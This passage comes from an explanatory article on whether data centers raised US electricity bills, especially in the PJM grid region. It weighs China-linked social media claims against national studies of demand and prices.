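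Actual bills have risen less, but still substantially. McCullough cited federal data showing that average residential prices rose 42 percent nationally in five years. Between March 2021 and March 2026, they rose 74 percent in Maryland and 94 percent in Washington, DC, both in PJM's territory. Engadget was right that people near data centers had reason to worry about their bills, but the number it used overstated the increase. The mistake was the reporters' own, since OpenAI did not list the figure among the posts' claims.

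### Studies of the whole country

In August the Daily Wire countered the posts with a study of all 50 states from the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group that blames high electricity prices mainly on the policies of Democratic-led states. *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?* (Pyle and Simmons, 2026) compared the number of data centers in each state with federal data on electricity prices and sales. It found almost no correlation between the number of data centers and current prices. The ten states with the most data centers paid an average of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and the others paid 14.39 cents.

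Price increases are more relevant, and they support the institute's case less. Between 2021 and 2025, electricity prices rose 26.5 percent in the top ten states and 21.1 percent elsewhere. With only 50 states, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so it neither shows that data centers raised prices nor rules it out. Pyle and Simmons nevertheless concluded that the data "firmly rejects" the idea that they did.

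The method is also crude. It counts a small server building and an enormous AI campus as one data center each, and it doesn't control for anything else that affects prices. Pyle and Simmons acknowledged that data centers look for states with cheap power, which could hide an effect on prices. The study is also careless in places. One table lists the average change for states whose sales grew by 0 to 5 percent as a decline of 0.9 percent.

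Its strongest finding concerns total electricity sales rather than data centers. In the states where sales grew faster from 2015 to 2025, prices rose by an average of 20 percent, compared with 39 percent in the rest. Other sources support this part of the argument better.

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) at the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024. After accounting for other influences such as rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates and California's wildfires, they found that 10 percent more demand was associated, on average, with an inflation-adjusted price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower.

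This happens because much of a grid's cost is fixed. If its wires and plants cost $100 million a year and it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of that cost. If a data center then increases sales by 10 percent without requiring new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour drops to about 9.1 cents.

But the benefit seems to have gone mostly to businesses. When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They thought the way utilities divide costs had favoured large customers. The average price across all customers, including warehouses and factories, can therefore fall without households saving much.

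A more recent study by EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, did find a gain for households. It estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent "for a fixed level of demand" (EPRI 2026). That condition matters because the posts were complaining about higher demand. To separate the effect of data centers on prices from the effect of prices on where companies build, the study used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers tend to be near those routes, and a plan from 1947 should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices.

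### Why a regional rise and a weak national link can both be real

Extra demand lowers electricity prices when a grid has power plants and wires to spare, and raises them when it doesn't. American grids had enough of both for most of the past decade, but PJM no longer does. A March 2026 presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, *Retail Electricity Prices*, repeated that growing demand had historically gone with lower prices, but warned that "the past may not be a prelude" and gave PJM as the example.

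The studies also mostly cover the period before capacity prices rose in PJM. Wiser and colleagues' data stop in 2024, and EPRI's map covers data centers built from 2015 to 2024. At the end of 2024, capacity in PJM still cost $28.92 per megawatt-day. The 50-state study includes 2025, but the higher price applied for only seven months of that year.

Comparing states is also a bad way to measure costs that cross state lines. A data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in Maryland, Ohio and New Jersey, because all four states buy capacity in the same auction. The increase may even affect Virginia less than its neighbors, since its largest utility owns many of its own power plants. Virginia has by far the most data centers, but Pyle and Simmons list it among five states with fast-growing electricity sales where prices rose by an average of only 13 percent in a decade. If Virginia's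 data centers were partly responsible for high bills in Maryland, a state comparison would still count those bills as evidence that data centers don't raise prices.

Prices can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to data centers. Maine is outside PJM, and its residential prices rose 73 percent in five years, almost as much as Maryland's. The storm repair charge at Maine's largest utility rose from about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2020 to 1.8 cents in late 2024. USAFacts, which publishes government data, concluded that AI data centers were unlikely to have caused large increases nationally or in most states through 2025, although there was some evidence of local ones.

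### How accurate the posts were

The China-linked posts were right in their main claim that data centers were raising electricity bills. Data centers were the largest single reason for PJM's high capacity prices, and households were paying part of the cost. PJM's shortfall also supports the posts' complaint about strain on the grid.

The cartoons and their captions were less reliable about who pays whom. The captions about ordinary people subsidising AI are defensible, because data centers raise a price that everybody pays. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told McCullough that utilities generally spread these increases across all their customers. But data centers pay for capacity too, and the money goes to the owners of power plants, so a cartoon of a data center tycoon getting rich from household electricity bills is wrong about who profits.

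The posts would also mislead anyone who thought that they described the whole country or that data centers accounted for most of a bill. They were broadly right about one part of the bill in Baltimore, but in Maine the cost of storm repairs was a better explanation for higher bills.
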